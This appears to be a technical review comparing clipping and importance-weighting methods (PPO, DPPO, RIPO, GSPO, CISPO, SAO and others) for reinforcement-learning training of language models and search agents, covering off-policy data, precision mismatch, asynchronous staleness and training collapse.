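Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping*, start from an approximation to the KL divergence for small changes, half the average of (ρ − 1)². A single token contributes ½μ(ρ − 1)² to this average. Allowing every token the same contribution gives the limit

|ρ − 1| ≤ √(δ/μ)

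They call the method Riemannian isometric policy optimisation (RIPO), because KL divergence defines a curved geometry on the set of policies.

*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead computes the highest and lowest ratios a token could have if the whole distribution stayed within a chosen divergence of the old one. For total variation, the limit is |ρ − 1| ≤ δ/μ, which is exactly DPPO's binary rule. For KL divergence in the direction TRPO uses, the limit is DPPO's binary KL rule, and both papers use a threshold of 0.05.

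The next table shows how far a token's probability can move in the favoured direction under each rule before its gradient becomes zero, using settings from the main experiments.

| Rule | Rising from 0.0001 | Rising from 0.01 | Rising from 0.8 | Falling from 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.00012 | 0.012 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Higher upper clip, 0.28 | 0.00013 | 0.013 | no limit | 0.79 |
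| RIPO, δ = 0.05 | 0.0023 | 0.032 | no limit | 0.77 |
| DPPO, total variation, δ = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.21 | no limit | 0.79 |
| DPPO or BandPO, KL, δ = 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.078 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

All these papers argue that PPO is too strict with rare tokens and too lax with common ones. But at these settings, only the KL rule restricts common tokens more than PPO does. RIPO's limit on |ρ − 1| is never below 0.22, so it is looser than ε = 0.2 for every token. Cai and colleagues illustrate their method with δ = 0.02, which would keep the token with probability 0.8 from rising much above 0.92, but their default in training is 0.05. Their gains over standard clipping therefore can't come from restricting common tokens.

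*BandPO* tests that restraint directly. Li, Wang and colleagues loosened the limit for common tokens to match the higher upper clip and left the rest of their rule unchanged. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics competitions, with 32 attempts per problem. All runs used a group baseline.

| Model | Standard clip | Higher upper clip | BandPO, loosened for common tokens | BandPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
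| Qwen 1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 39.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen 3B | 17.6 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 50.6 | 51.4 |
| Llama 8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.2 | 47.4 |

Restraining common tokens helped on all four models, but by at most 1.5 points. On the 3B model, BandPO removed the gradient from about as many tokens as the standard clip did, but almost none of them were rare tokens with rising probabilities. Under the standard clip, such tokens made up to 60% of clipped tokens in the first 50 steps, when the model's outputs were quickly becoming less varied.

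RIPO produced larger gains. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it averaged 38.5 over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 28.5 for standard clipping and 30.6 for clipping with a higher upper limit. Accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed between 40.8 and 43.8 when the limits for rising and falling probabilities were equal or nearly so. When probabilities could rise much more than they could fall, accuracy dropped to about 28, and outputs became increasingly random before training collapsed. Cai and colleagues take this as a warning against raising only the upper limit.

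### Capping the weight instead of removing the gradient

The company MiniMax ran into the rare-token problem while training a reasoning model, as described in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Aha" were rare in the base model's output but often marked points where the model changed its approach. Their ratios rose quickly, so clipping removed their gradients after the first of 16 updates on each batch. Raising the upper clipping limit helped less than MiniMax had hoped.

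Its alternative, clipped importance-sampling policy optimisation (CISPO), follows the gradient

min(ρ_t, c) A_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

where c is a cap on the weight. No token ever loses its gradient. With a cap of 3, the rare token with a ratio of 100 would get a weight of 3, where PPO gives it 0. On mathematics with a 32B Qwen model, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half as many training steps.

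Reports about CISPO's stability conflict. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues that found CISPO had the best long-run performance among recent algorithms. But in Qi and colleagues' experiments, it collapsed on the small test and in one of the five larger configurations.

CISPO limits how much a token contributes to each update but not how far the token's probability can move. If a failed run has pushed a token's probability from 0.99 down to 0.49, the token's weight is still about 0.5, so training keeps pushing the probability down. Such updates caused the collapse in a small test by Qi and colleagues, who chose a low-precision number format to expose instability. CISPO may therefore do better in other systems. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that MiniMax kept a version of it to train its later agent models.

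### Entropy as a check on the other tokens

Every rule so far except top-K depends only on the token the model wrote. In *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) give an example with four tokens whose probabilities change from 0.85, 0, 0.15 and 0 to 0.82, 0.064, 0.07 and 0.046. If the model wrote the first token, its ratio is 0.96 and PPO does not clip it. But the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, has risen from 0.42 to 0.67.

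Their method adds a second condition to ordinary clipping. It removes a token's gradient if the entropy of the next-token distribution has changed by more than 5% in either direction. This condition clipped 20% of tokens, compared with 0.02% for PPO's clip. Adding the entropy condition to DAPO raised AIME 2025 accuracy from 45.9% to 48.4% on a 7B model and from 30.3% to 31.8% on a 1.5B model. On AIME 2024, the 7B model gained only 0.1 points.

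An entropy ratio is also a relative measure, so it can misjudge change too. If a token's probability falls from 0.999 to 0.998 and one other token has the rest, the entropy rises by about 80%, although only 0.001 of the probability has moved. This helps to explain why most of the tokens the method removed were ones where the model was nearly certain. But if two tokens swap probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy doesn't change, so the ordinary clip is still needed. The entropy rule also ignores direction, so it can remove gradients that would have pulled the policy back.

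### Ratios over whole responses and prefixes

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) drops the token as the unit of clipping. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that the reward belongs to a whole response, so the ratio should too. For a response of T tokens, it uses the geometric mean of the token ratios

s = (ρ_1 ρ_2 … ρ_T)^(1/T)

and applies the clipped objective to s. Without the root, a few tokens could make the ratio fluctuate wildly, and responses of different lengths would need different clip ranges. When s passes the limit, every token in the response loses its gradient.

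The geometric mean, s, responds more to a small change in every token's ratio than to a large change in one. If one token in 1,000 has a ratio of 100 and the rest have ratios of 1, s is only 1.005, whereas a ratio of 1.01 for every token gives an s of 1.01. Rises and falls also cancel, so s is exactly 1 if half the ratios are 2 and half are 0.5. GSPO's clip range is narrow to suit such an average, extending about 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above. In a response of 1,000 tokens, GSPO would therefore treat the two earlier cases much as PPO does. The rare token's jump takes s past the upper limit and removes the gradient from the whole response, while the common token's fall takes s only to 0.9998, which is inside the range.

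The benefit seems to come from dropping whole responses rather than from the new weight. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), a 30B mixture-of-experts model learned about equally well when the researchers kept GSPO's clipping but removed its importance weights. *ACLArena* (2026) uses GSPO to train agents on long tasks because token ratios can build up into unstable gradients. *HISPO* (2026) criticizes GSPO for treating a long piece of reasoning as a single unit. This matters for search agents too, because one bad query and four good ones would share the same ratio. Some trainers compute a ratio for each turn instead.

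Prefix ratios are a compromise between token-level and whole-response ratios. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that DPPO applies the same threshold at every position, although a change early in a response alters the context for everything after it. Its method keeps DPPO's divergence but tightens the threshold as drift builds up.

*EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the product of all the ratios up to and including the current token as the weight. This makes the surrogate exact, because the product also corrects for the change in which states the policy reaches. In the earlier example with two searches, this weight would give the second search its true contribution of −0.12 instead of +0.06.

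A product of hundreds of ratios is too noisy to train on, so at token t EPIC takes the t-th root of the product, which gives the geometric mean of the ratios but is no longer exact. The limit on this mean is tighter at later tokens. With EPIC's settings and an average token probability of 0.8, I calculate upper limits of about 1.07 at the first token, 1.006 at the hundredth and 1.0016 at the thousandth. Small changes in the same direction can therefore reach the limit even if PPO would not clip any single token.

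### Conflicting rankings

Cai and colleagues tested RIPO on an 8B model, and Li, Wu and colleagues later included it in a comparison on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. The two groups share some members, and both took eight gradient steps per batch on nearly the same mathematics problems. The benchmarks differ, so only the order within each column is comparable.

| Method | Cai and colleagues, 8B | *EPIC*, 30B mixture-of-experts |
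|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the standard clip | 28.5 | 28.7 |
| Higher upper clip (DAPO) | 30.6 | 35.5 |
| GSPO | 32.1 | 32.8 |
| RIPO | 38.5 | 33.0 |
| EPIC | not tested | 39.3 |

Each new method ranks first in the paper that introduced it. RIPO led the higher upper clip by 7.9 points in the first comparison and trailed it by 2.5 in the second. The 30B scores average three runs, so the change of model or settings is a more likely explanation for the reversal than chance. Li, Wu and colleagues used the published default limits for the rival methods, and these may not suit a mixture-of-experts model. They also chose each run's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks they report.

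The standard clip comes last in both columns, which is reasonable evidence that a fixed symmetric limit slows learning when a trainer takes many steps per batch. The higher upper clip probably slows it too, since Qi and colleagues improved on that version by freeing rare tokens from the clip. There is much less agreement about the best replacement, and developers of large models also differ. According to *EPIC*, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 still clip token by token, while Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld use GSPO.

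### Evidence from search agents

Nearly all these experiments use mathematics problems and group baselines. The model writes one uninterrupted response, and every token in it gets the same advantage. With a search agent trained with PPO, search results interrupt the response, and each token gets its own advantage estimate. Training also often takes only one or two gradient steps per batch, so any clipping rule has less effect.

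Cai and colleagues ran the most relevant test. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on Jin and colleagues' search data and measured accuracy on four question-answering datasets.

| Dataset | GRPO | RIPO |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.9 | 67.4 |
| PopQA | 34.5 | 39.8 |
| HotpotQA | 25.1 | 30.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 30.4 | 35.5 |

The gain is similar on all four, which is more convincing than any single score. But this test also used a group baseline, and it compared RIPO only with standard GRPO. GRPO has often become unstable in other search experiments, so RIPO may have scored higher because it avoided a collapse rather than because it learned more from rare tokens.

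A separate test used PPO with a critic, but on school mathematics and with only two updates per batch. RIPO's limits raised accuracy over the standard clip at all four model sizes, from 58.0% to 61.1% at 0.5B and from 93.2% to 94.4% at 14B. Qi and colleagues tried DPPO on a sudoku task with several turns, again with a group baseline, and it learned faster than ratio clipping.

None of these experiments trains a search agent with a critic, so the benefit of the new rules in that setting is still unproven. DPPO's binary form would be the easiest to try because it needs only the token probabilities that a PPO trainer already has.

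## When the logged data come from a different policy

The probability ratio is meaningful only if its denominator comes from the behaviour policy μ that produced the log. Four things can cause logged searches to stop matching the policy being trained.

| Source of the difference | What happens | Does the logged token probability capture it? |
|---|---|---|
| Later minibatches | the policy changes while the trainer works through one batch | yes |
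| Asynchronous collection | a slow search finishes after the trainer has already updated the policy | yes |
| Training-inference mismatch | the generating and training software compute different probabilities from the same parameters | yes, but a recomputed probability hides it |
| Selection or steering | a procedure such as best-of-n or tree search decides which runs enter the log | no |

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) splits the ratio in a way that separates the first three. Let π_old be the probability that the training software computes with the parameters that wrote the token. Then

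ρ_t = (π / π_old) × (π_old / μ)

The first factor is staleness, the change in the parameters since the agent wrote the token, whether from later minibatches or asynchronous collection. The second factor is the mismatch between the two pieces of software. Neither factor includes selection, because selection happens after the model assigns its probabilities.

### Best-of-four and tree search

Suppose the policy finds a good answer with probability 0.2, and the trainer runs it four times and logs only the best attempt. All four attempts fail with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%, so 59% of the logged attempts are good answers. The token probabilities logged for the good answer still multiply to 0.2, so if the policy hasn't changed, the trainer computes a ratio of 0.2/0.2 = 1 and treats the data as on-policy. The correct weights are 0.2/0.59 = 0.34 for the good answer and 0.8/0.41 = 1.95 for a failure.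 Applying them lowers the estimated success rate from 59% to the policy's actual 20%.

Clipping then acts on the wrong ratio. If an update raises the good answer's probability to 0.25, the trainer computes a ratio of 1.25, although the true ratio is 0.42.

Selection also distorts advantage estimates. The earlier agent chooses evenly between queries with success rates of 90% and 70%. In a best-of-four log, a failure appears only if all four attempts fail, which happens 0.16% of the time. The logged success rates are 99.9% after the better query and 99.7% after the worse one, so a critic trained on this log would assign them almost the same value.

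Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, state that an unbiased gradient requires the policy in the denominator of the ratio to be the one that did the sampling. When only selected runs are logged, the denominator must be the probability that the whole procedure, including selection, logs a given trajectory. If the reward is 0 or 1, the success rate is s and the best of n attempts is logged, the correct weights are s/(1 − (1−s)ⁿ) for a success and 1/(1−s)ⁿ⁻¹ for a failure. The trainer has to estimate s for every question and estimate advantages for the policy rather than for the selection procedure. Logging every attempt and training on all of them is easier because it requires no correction for selection.

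Data from tree search are harder to correct. A procedure that always expands the highest-scoring branch gives every other branch probability 0, so reweighting the data can't recover the rewards those branches would have produced. A procedure that chooses branches at random could log the probability of each choice, but the trainer would also have to account for any later selection among the finished runs.

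Trainers can also skip the correction and imitate the selected runs. In the two-query example, the better query makes up 56% of the log instead of 50%, so imitation would still favour it. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* offers a justification for a related approach, deriving a group-baseline update without assuming any particular data distribution. It recommends limiting policy changes and deliberately shaping the data. Updates on selected data may well improve an agent, but without the weights they no longer estimate the gradient of its expected reward.

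### What a token's own ratio leaves out

Even with correct probabilities, PPO weights each token only by its own ratio. The exact correction multiplies all the ratios in the run. The ratios before token t account for the chance of reaching the state at t, and those after it account for how the new policy would finish the run.

In the earlier example with two searches, the trainer should weight runs that began with the encyclopaedia by 1.75 and runs that began with the archive by 0.5 when it evaluates the second search. Token-level weights leave the two groups in their original proportions, which is why the surrogate was wrong.

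Qi and colleagues give an exact formula for the omitted error. It multiplies each token's ρ_t − 1 by one minus the product of all later ratios. The error is zero if the update changes the probability of only one token in the run, and it can be large when many tokens change together.

Using the full product of ratios removes this error but adds variance. Each ratio averages 1 over tokens drawn from μ. If its standard deviation is d in every state, the product over T tokens has variance (1 + d²)ᵀ − 1. With d = 0.05, the variance is 0.28 after 100 tokens and 11 after 1,000. The next table shows the effective sample size as a share of the runs in the batch.

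| Standard deviation of each ratio | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 78% | 8% | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 37% | 0.005% | almost 0 |

With d = 0.05 and 1,000 tokens per search, a batch of 512 searches gives about as much information as 42 equally weighted ones. Li and Liu call the whole-sequence weight the theoretically "purest" estimator, but they judge estimators by variance as well as bias. Token-level weights avoid this variance but introduce bias.

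### Different probabilities from the same parameters

Trainers usually generate text with software built for speed, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with other software, such as FSDP. Yao, Liu and colleagues loaded the same parameters into both and found that they gave significantly different token probabilities. For certain tokens, vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP gave 0. As a result, the first gradient step, which should be on-policy, is slightly off-policy.

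Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attribute most of the problem to rounding. Both programs normally use BF16, a 16-bit number format that covers a wide range with little precision. The next number after 1 that can be represented is about 1.0078 in BF16 and about 1.001 in FP16, an older 16-bit format. The programs carry out operations in different orders, so they round differently, and the differences accumulate as the response gets longer. With a 1.5B model, switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

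They then trained that model on the 1,460 solvable mathematics problems described earlier. Where the table gives two figures, each comes from a different training framework.

| Method | Format | Peak training accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no correction for mismatch | BF16 | 73%, 84% | collapsed early |
| GRPO with capped token weights | BF16 | 82%, 88% | collapsed later |
| GRPO with whole-response weights, dropping responses above a limit | BF16 | 95% | stable but slow |
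| Policy gradient with whole-response weights | FP16 | 99% | stable and fast |

The third and fourth rows fit the variance calculation. Whole-response weights were noisy under BF16, but under FP16 they stayed close enough to 1 to use without a cap. The differences between methods almost disappeared once they all used FP16. FP16 also gave better results with a 14B model and a 30B mixture-of-experts model. LoRA training, which updates only small added matrices, collapsed after about 600 steps under BF16 but not under FP16.

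This is strong evidence that rounding caused the failures in these experiments, especially since raising precision another way also helped. Training in BF16 was fully stable when generation used 32-bit precision, although generation took nearly three times as long. FP16 has a narrow range, with a maximum of about 66,000. Trainers have to rescale the loss to keep small gradients from rounding to zero, and values in very large models might exceed the maximum. Higher precision also doesn't reduce staleness.

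Reweighting the gradient improves the policy as the training software computes it, but users receive the policy as the generating software computes it. Higher precision has an advantage over any reweighting because it reduces the difference between the two.

### Truncated importance weights

Yao and colleagues' remedy keeps BF16 and multiplies each token's clipped gradient by

min(π_old / μ, C)

This is a truncated importance weight, which corrects for the mismatch up to a cap C. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that it improved ordinary BF16 training and stabilised training even when the generating software stored the model in a much lower-precision format to save time.

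In Qi and colleagues' DPPO experiments, by contrast, truncation made two methods collapse sooner and score substantially lower. The methods were plain importance weighting and MiniRL, a version of PPO that clips against recomputed probabilities. The researchers suggest that rare tokens have the most variable ratios, so a cap mainly weakens the updates for those tokens. With a cap of 3, a token with a ratio of 10 gets 30% of its proper weight.

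The results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments use different baselines. The favourable experiments compare truncated weights with no correction for the mismatch, while Qi and colleagues compare them with the same weights untruncated. A truncated correction can be better than none but worse than a full one. The table above is consistent with this, since truncated weights delayed the collapse of GRPO without preventing it. Whether truncation is enough for a long run is still disputed, and a small test on a 1.5B model can't settle that for larger systems.

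### The decoupled objective

In PPO's ratio, the old policy has two jobs. It is the denominator of the importance weight, and it is the anchor from which clipping measures movement. Hilton and colleagues argue that only the first job requires the behaviour policy. The anchor can be any recent policy, which they call the proximal policy, because its purpose is to limit how fast the policy changes. Their decoupled objective is

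L_t = (π_prox / μ) × min( r A_t, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_t ), with r = π / π_prox

Here r is a ratio, not the reward. Suppose a search began several updates ago. One of its tokens had probability 0.30 when the agent wrote it, 0.45 under a recent policy and 0.47 now. The token's advantage is positive and ε is 0.2.

| Objective | Importance weight | Ratio that clipping tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
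| Behaviour policy for both jobs | 1.57 | 1.57 | no gradient |
| Recent policy for both jobs | 1.04 | 1.04 | gradient with the wrong weight |
| Decoupled | 1.57 | 1.04 | gradient with the right weight |

Hilton and colleagues tested all three on 16 video games, with deliberate delays between collecting data and training on it. Using the recent policy for both jobs made training highly unstable after even a small delay. Using the behaviour policy for both slowed learning at short delays. The decoupled objective lost little performance until the data were about eight iterations old, or more than 500,000 game steps. They concluded that a policy can move far from the one that collected the data as long as it doesn't move too fast, and that trust-region arguments are therefore wrong about what matters.

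An exception in their own results was very stale data, where the extra stability from anchoring to the behaviour policy helped. They also kept the importance weights below 100, so the method still had some limit relative to the behaviour policy.

The training framework verl implements the decoupled objective with three policies, namely the behaviour policy that generated the text, a recomputed proximal policy and the current policy. According to its documentation, this allows training on data from any behaviour policy, including older checkpoints and stored runs, while clipping still limits each update. If only selected runs were used, the correction would also have to include each run's probability of being selected.

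### DPPO's anchor test

The DPPO paper tested the decoupled design on a language model. The training software recomputed the proximal policy's probabilities from the parameters that generated the batch, and these served as the anchor. MiniRL, which uses this anchor, collapsed. Qi and colleagues then changed only the anchor in their stable KL version of DPPO, from logged to recomputed probabilities. The mismatch between the training and generation software grew, and the run collapsed. A third run also collapsed when they made the same change to the minimal mask, which removes only large falls in probability.

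Clipping relative to the recomputed probability can allow updates that clipping relative to the logged one would block. Suppose the generating software gave a token a probability of 0.9, the training software gives it 0.5 with the same parameters, and an update on a failed run lowers that to 0.45. The ratio to the recomputed probability is 0.9, which is inside the clip range, so training keeps lowering the token's probability. The ratio to the logged probability is 0.5, which is outside the range, so clipping would remove the gradient.

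This probably explains why the same idea worked in the video games. Hilton and colleagues' artificial delay made the data stale, but their experiment did not test two programs that give different results with the same parameters. If staleness is the only problem, a recent anchor is enough to limit how fast the policy changes. In the DPPO test, such an anchor hid the growing part of the gap.

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, which introduced MiniRL, recommends reducing the gap between the generating and training policies by bringing their software closer together and keeping staleness moderate. If the software mismatch is already small, the logged and recomputed anchors nearly coincide in synchronous training, so the recomputed anchor may be safe there. The DPPO test used a model and number format with a large mismatch, so it shows that the recomputed anchor is unsafe under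 those conditions, not that it always fails. Logged probabilities are still the better default for a search agent, since they also save a pass through the model that adds about 25% to training compute.

### Asynchronous collection

In synchronous training, the trainer waits for the slowest search in the batch while other processors sit idle. An asynchronous system keeps generating runs while the trainer updates the policy. *Relax* (2026) reports that one such system, AReaL, trains up to 2.77 times as fast.

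A run's lag is the number of updates since its tokens were written. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up while the model is still generating from the lag that builds up while a finished run waits in the pool. A long search adds to the first kind even if the trainer uses the run as soon as it finishes. Some systems also load new parameters in the middle of a run, so its first and last queries may come from different policies. Tong, Li and Sheng (2026), in *Importance Sampling Done Right with Off-Policy Data in Fully-Utilized LLM RL Systems*, distinguish these mixed runs from batches in which each run comes from a single policy but the runs differ in age.

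Stale runs can have lower pass rates because their questions are harder. *DORA* (2026) examined 365,120 responses from a system that capped lag at three policy versions. Fresh responses passed 58.9% of the time and those one version old passed 55.6%, but the gap vanished among questions of equal difficulty. Hard questions produce longer responses, which are more likely to finish after a policy update. A trainer that discards old runs would therefore discard disproportionately many hard questions.

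This result is about the quality of the data and doesn't show whether training on it is stable. *GAC* (2026) trained the same model with different lags. The synchronous run stayed stable, while the runs with lags of 8, 16 and 32 updates collapsed at around steps 220, 150 and 130, respectively.

### Lag and learning rate

The policy may move a long way in eight updates or hardly at all, so the lag alone is a poor measure of how stale the data are. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both the learning rate and the number of updates between synchronisations, S. They trained Llama models with 1B and 3B parameters on mathematics, using ordinary GRPO with clipping but no additional correction for staleness. The table shows the update at which training collapsed, and the results were the same for both models.

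| Updates between synchronisations | Rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Every run was stable when the product of S and the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and every run collapsed when it was at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. Doubling the delay therefore meant halving the learning rate to keep training stable. Among the runs that collapsed, the time of collapse depended only on the learning rate and doubled when the rate was halved. A lower rate can thus postpone a collapse without preventing it, so someone who stops training at update 300 might mistake the last run in the table for a stable one.

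Longer runs support the boundary. With S = 32 and learning rates of 8 × 10⁻⁸ or less, the 3B model trained for about 1,400 updates without collapsing. Qwen3-8B followed the same timing pattern at S = 16 but took twice as many updates to collapse at a given learning rate, so the constants differ between models. The researchers ran most settings only once and could date a collapse only to the nearest synchronisation.

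Su and colleagues' convergence analysis suggests something similar for PPO with a critic. Its asynchronous version adds a penalty for staleness and limits the critic's learning rate according to the delay. *Stale but Stable* (2026) instead narrows the clip range, but only for the stalest tokens. It argues that using one narrow range for all tokens would slow learning from reliable data, while using one wide range would allow overly large updates from the stalest tokens.

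### SAO on long agent runs

The most direct test on agents with tools is Hou and colleagues' single-rollout asynchronous optimisation (SAO), the method that updates its critic twice for every policy update. To reduce the effect of lag, SAO trains on one attempt per question, so a finished run doesn't wait for other attempts at the same question. It also uses only the logged probabilities. Hou and colleagues consider it impractical to recompute the right old probabilities when parameters change during a run, because that would require storing past checkpoints.

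SAO also replaces PPO's clip with a two-sided mask. A token contributes only if its ratio is between 0.7 and 6 for mathematics with Python, or between 0.2 and 4 for coding, whatever the sign of its advantage. The mask therefore ignores every token with an extreme ratio, including those that have moved far in the wrong direction, which PPO would still correct.

In the mathematics experiments, each run could have up to 128,000 tokens.

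| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a recomputed old policy | 84.2% | 54.8% | collapsed near step 160 |
| GRPO with SAO's ratio and mask | 93.5% | 70.8% | stable |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% | stable for about 1,000 steps |

The new ratio and mask account for most of the improvement, but much of that comes from training for longer, since the first row gives the last valid score before the collapse. The comparison also changes the anchor and the mask together, so it supports the DPPO result but can't separate their effects. VAPO collapsed near step 90 while clipping almost no tokens, so a low clip fraction doesn't show that asynchronous training is safe.

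SWE-Bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix real software bugs, in this case within 300 turns. SAO scored 29.8% on it, compared with 27.0% for GRPO with the same mask and 23.0% for the model before training. Z.ai also used SAO to train GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters. SAO relies on extensive pretraining of the critic, but *Li²SAO* (2026) reproduces the method in a lighter form that starts the critic from the policy's checkpoint.

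Hou and colleagues don't report how many updates old their data were, so SAO's stability doesn't show how old the data can safely be. SAO trained for 1,000 steps at a policy learning rate of 10⁻⁶, while Song and colleagues' uncorrected GRPO runs at that rate collapsed within 32 updates, even at the shortest delay. The models and tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that the choice of ratio and mask affects how old the data can be before training becomes unstable. Neither group trained an agent to search documents, where the delay would also depend on the speed of the search engine.

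## Collapse and drift in long training runs

Jin and colleagues preferred PPO to GRPO for training search agents because GRPO's reward eventually collapsed, while PPO's stayed stable through all 500 steps. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling*, ran PPO in nearly the same setup, but their 7B agent's success rate on Natural Questions and HotpotQA rose quickly, peaked, and then fell well below the level of earlier checkpoints. Their curves average three trials, so a single unlucky run is a less likely explanation.

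The two groups' training setups differed only slightly. Both started from Qwen2.5-7B, collected 512 runs per batch, and used the same learning rates, clip range (0.2), λ (1) and weight on the reference-model penalty (0.001).

| Setting | Jin and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training length | 500 steps | 4 epochs |
| Runs per gradient step | 256 | 256, and 128 in a harder test |
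| Most turns per question | 4 | 3 |
| GPUs sharing one copy of the text generator | 1 | 4 |

The number of gradient steps per batch can't explain the conflict. The four epochs are probably passes over the training questions, and both groups took two steps per batch in their main experiments. Four passes over every batch would make the data much staler, but in the harder test Li and colleagues count one on-policy update and three off-policy ones per batch, which is what a single pass gives. Run length doesn't explain the conflict either, because the failed run that Li and colleagues describe in detail broke down between steps 250 and 300, well before step 500.

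Jin and colleagues' own tests suggest that PPO's stability was fragile. When the search engine returned five passages instead of three, the PPO agent reached the highest reward of any setting within 200 steps, then declined and became more erratic. Its final average was 0.400, compared with 0.431 for three passages. If two extra passages can destabilize training, differences in software might too. For example, splitting the text generator across four GPUs changes the order in which it adds numbers, which may change the training-inference mismatch. Neither group reports measuring this effect, and the cause of the conflict is still unknown.

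### The failed run

In the failed run, the critic's advantages began to swing widely around step 250. The share of valid actions (search calls the software could carry out) fell sharply. The gradient norm, a measure of the gradient's size, then exploded, and the success rate dropped.

Li and colleagues print two outputs from just before the collapse. In the earlier one, the model searches for pelvic inflammatory disease, its diagnosis and chlamydial infections. Stray pieces of tags appear between the searches, but the model still chooses an answer. In the later one, it describes a patient's symptoms as "worsened by eating and improved by eating" and writes a damaged search tag. Soon afterwards, it increasingly failed to follow the required format. Both outputs respond to medical questions, so this run may have used different training data from Jin and colleagues' agents. The collapses on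 Natural Questions and HotpotQA are separate evidence.

Most of the clipped tokens in these outputs were parts of tags, such as angle brackets. Tags recur in every turn, and a damaged tag does more harm than a badly worded query because the software doesn't detect the query and runs no search. As in the earlier example of ten tag tokens, such damage can build up quickly while every ratio stays inside the clip range.

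The agent's success rate fell along with its valid actions, so the run is better described as a breakdown of the output format than as reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task. Li and colleagues nevertheless call the combination of swinging advantages and falling valid actions a typical signature of reward hacking.

The cause of the breakdown is less clear. Critic errors may have produced bad updates that damaged the tags. Or the tags may have been damaged first, leading to texts unlike any the critic was trained on, which would make its predictions worse. One run isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, and each problem could make the other worse.

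### Splitting the gradient into three terms

The first version of the paper, from November 2025, explained the instability by splitting PPO's gradient into three terms. Let A_t be the true advantage, Â_t the critic-based estimate and M_t the clipping mask, which is 0 for clipped tokens. Averaged over the tokens the model wrote,

g = E[ρ_t A_t ∇ log π] + E[ρ_t (Â_t − A_t) ∇ log π] − E[(1 − M_t) ρ_t Â_t ∇ log π]

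The three terms are the off-policy gradient with correct advantages, the contribution of advantage errors, and the clipping bias, which is the gradient that clipping removes. The split is an identity, so it holds for any batch. Suppose a token has a true advantage of +0.1 and the critic's error raises the estimate to +0.4. The table shows the token's weight in each term with a clip range of 0.2.

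| Ratio | Off-policy term | Advantage error | Clipping bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.45 | −0.60 | 0 |

At a ratio of 1.1, three quarters of the token's weight comes from the critic's error, and clipping does not reduce that error. At a ratio of 1.5, clipping removes both the error and the useful part of the weight.

A trainer can't compute the first two terms separately, because the true advantage is unknown. The clipping bias can be computed from quantities the trainer already has, so Li and colleagues use it to gauge how unreliable a batch is. In a token-level PPO run, they found that the norm of the clipping bias and the norm of PPO's gradient grew together, and that the ratios had a heavy tail, with a few tokens' ratios far from 1. This correlation doesn't show that clipping caused the instability, because the gradient that clipping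 removes and the gradient that remains both grow when ratios or advantage estimates become extreme.

### ST-PPO and its revision

Their remedy, which the first version called ST-PPO, makes two changes to PPO. It replaces the token ratios with one ratio per turn, computed as a geometric mean, as GSPO does over a whole response. The trainer uses the loss mask to find the turns, counting each unbroken stretch of the model's own tokens as one turn. The critic still makes a prediction at every token, unlike in *Turn-PPO*. But because the tokens in a turn share a ratio, each token's gradient is weighted by the average of the turn's unclipped advantages. If a turn has two tokens with advantages of +0.3 and −0.1, each gets +0.1.

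Suppose one tag token in a 50-token turn has a ratio of 3 and the other tokens have ratios of 1. The turn's ratio is only 1.02. If the run failed, token-level PPO gives the tag token three times its normal weight, while the turn-level version gives it almost its normal weight. The smaller weight should help prevent the kind of failure described above. If the run succeeded, token-level PPO clips the tag token, but the turn-level version lets its probability keep rising.

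At a clip range of 0.2, a turn-level ratio seldom triggers clipping because it is the geometric mean of the turn's token ratios. In a 50-token turn, the token ratios would have to multiply to about 9,100 before their geometric mean reached 1.2. Li and colleagues present their method's lower clip fraction as a sign of more reliable updates, but part of the reduction comes from the averaging.

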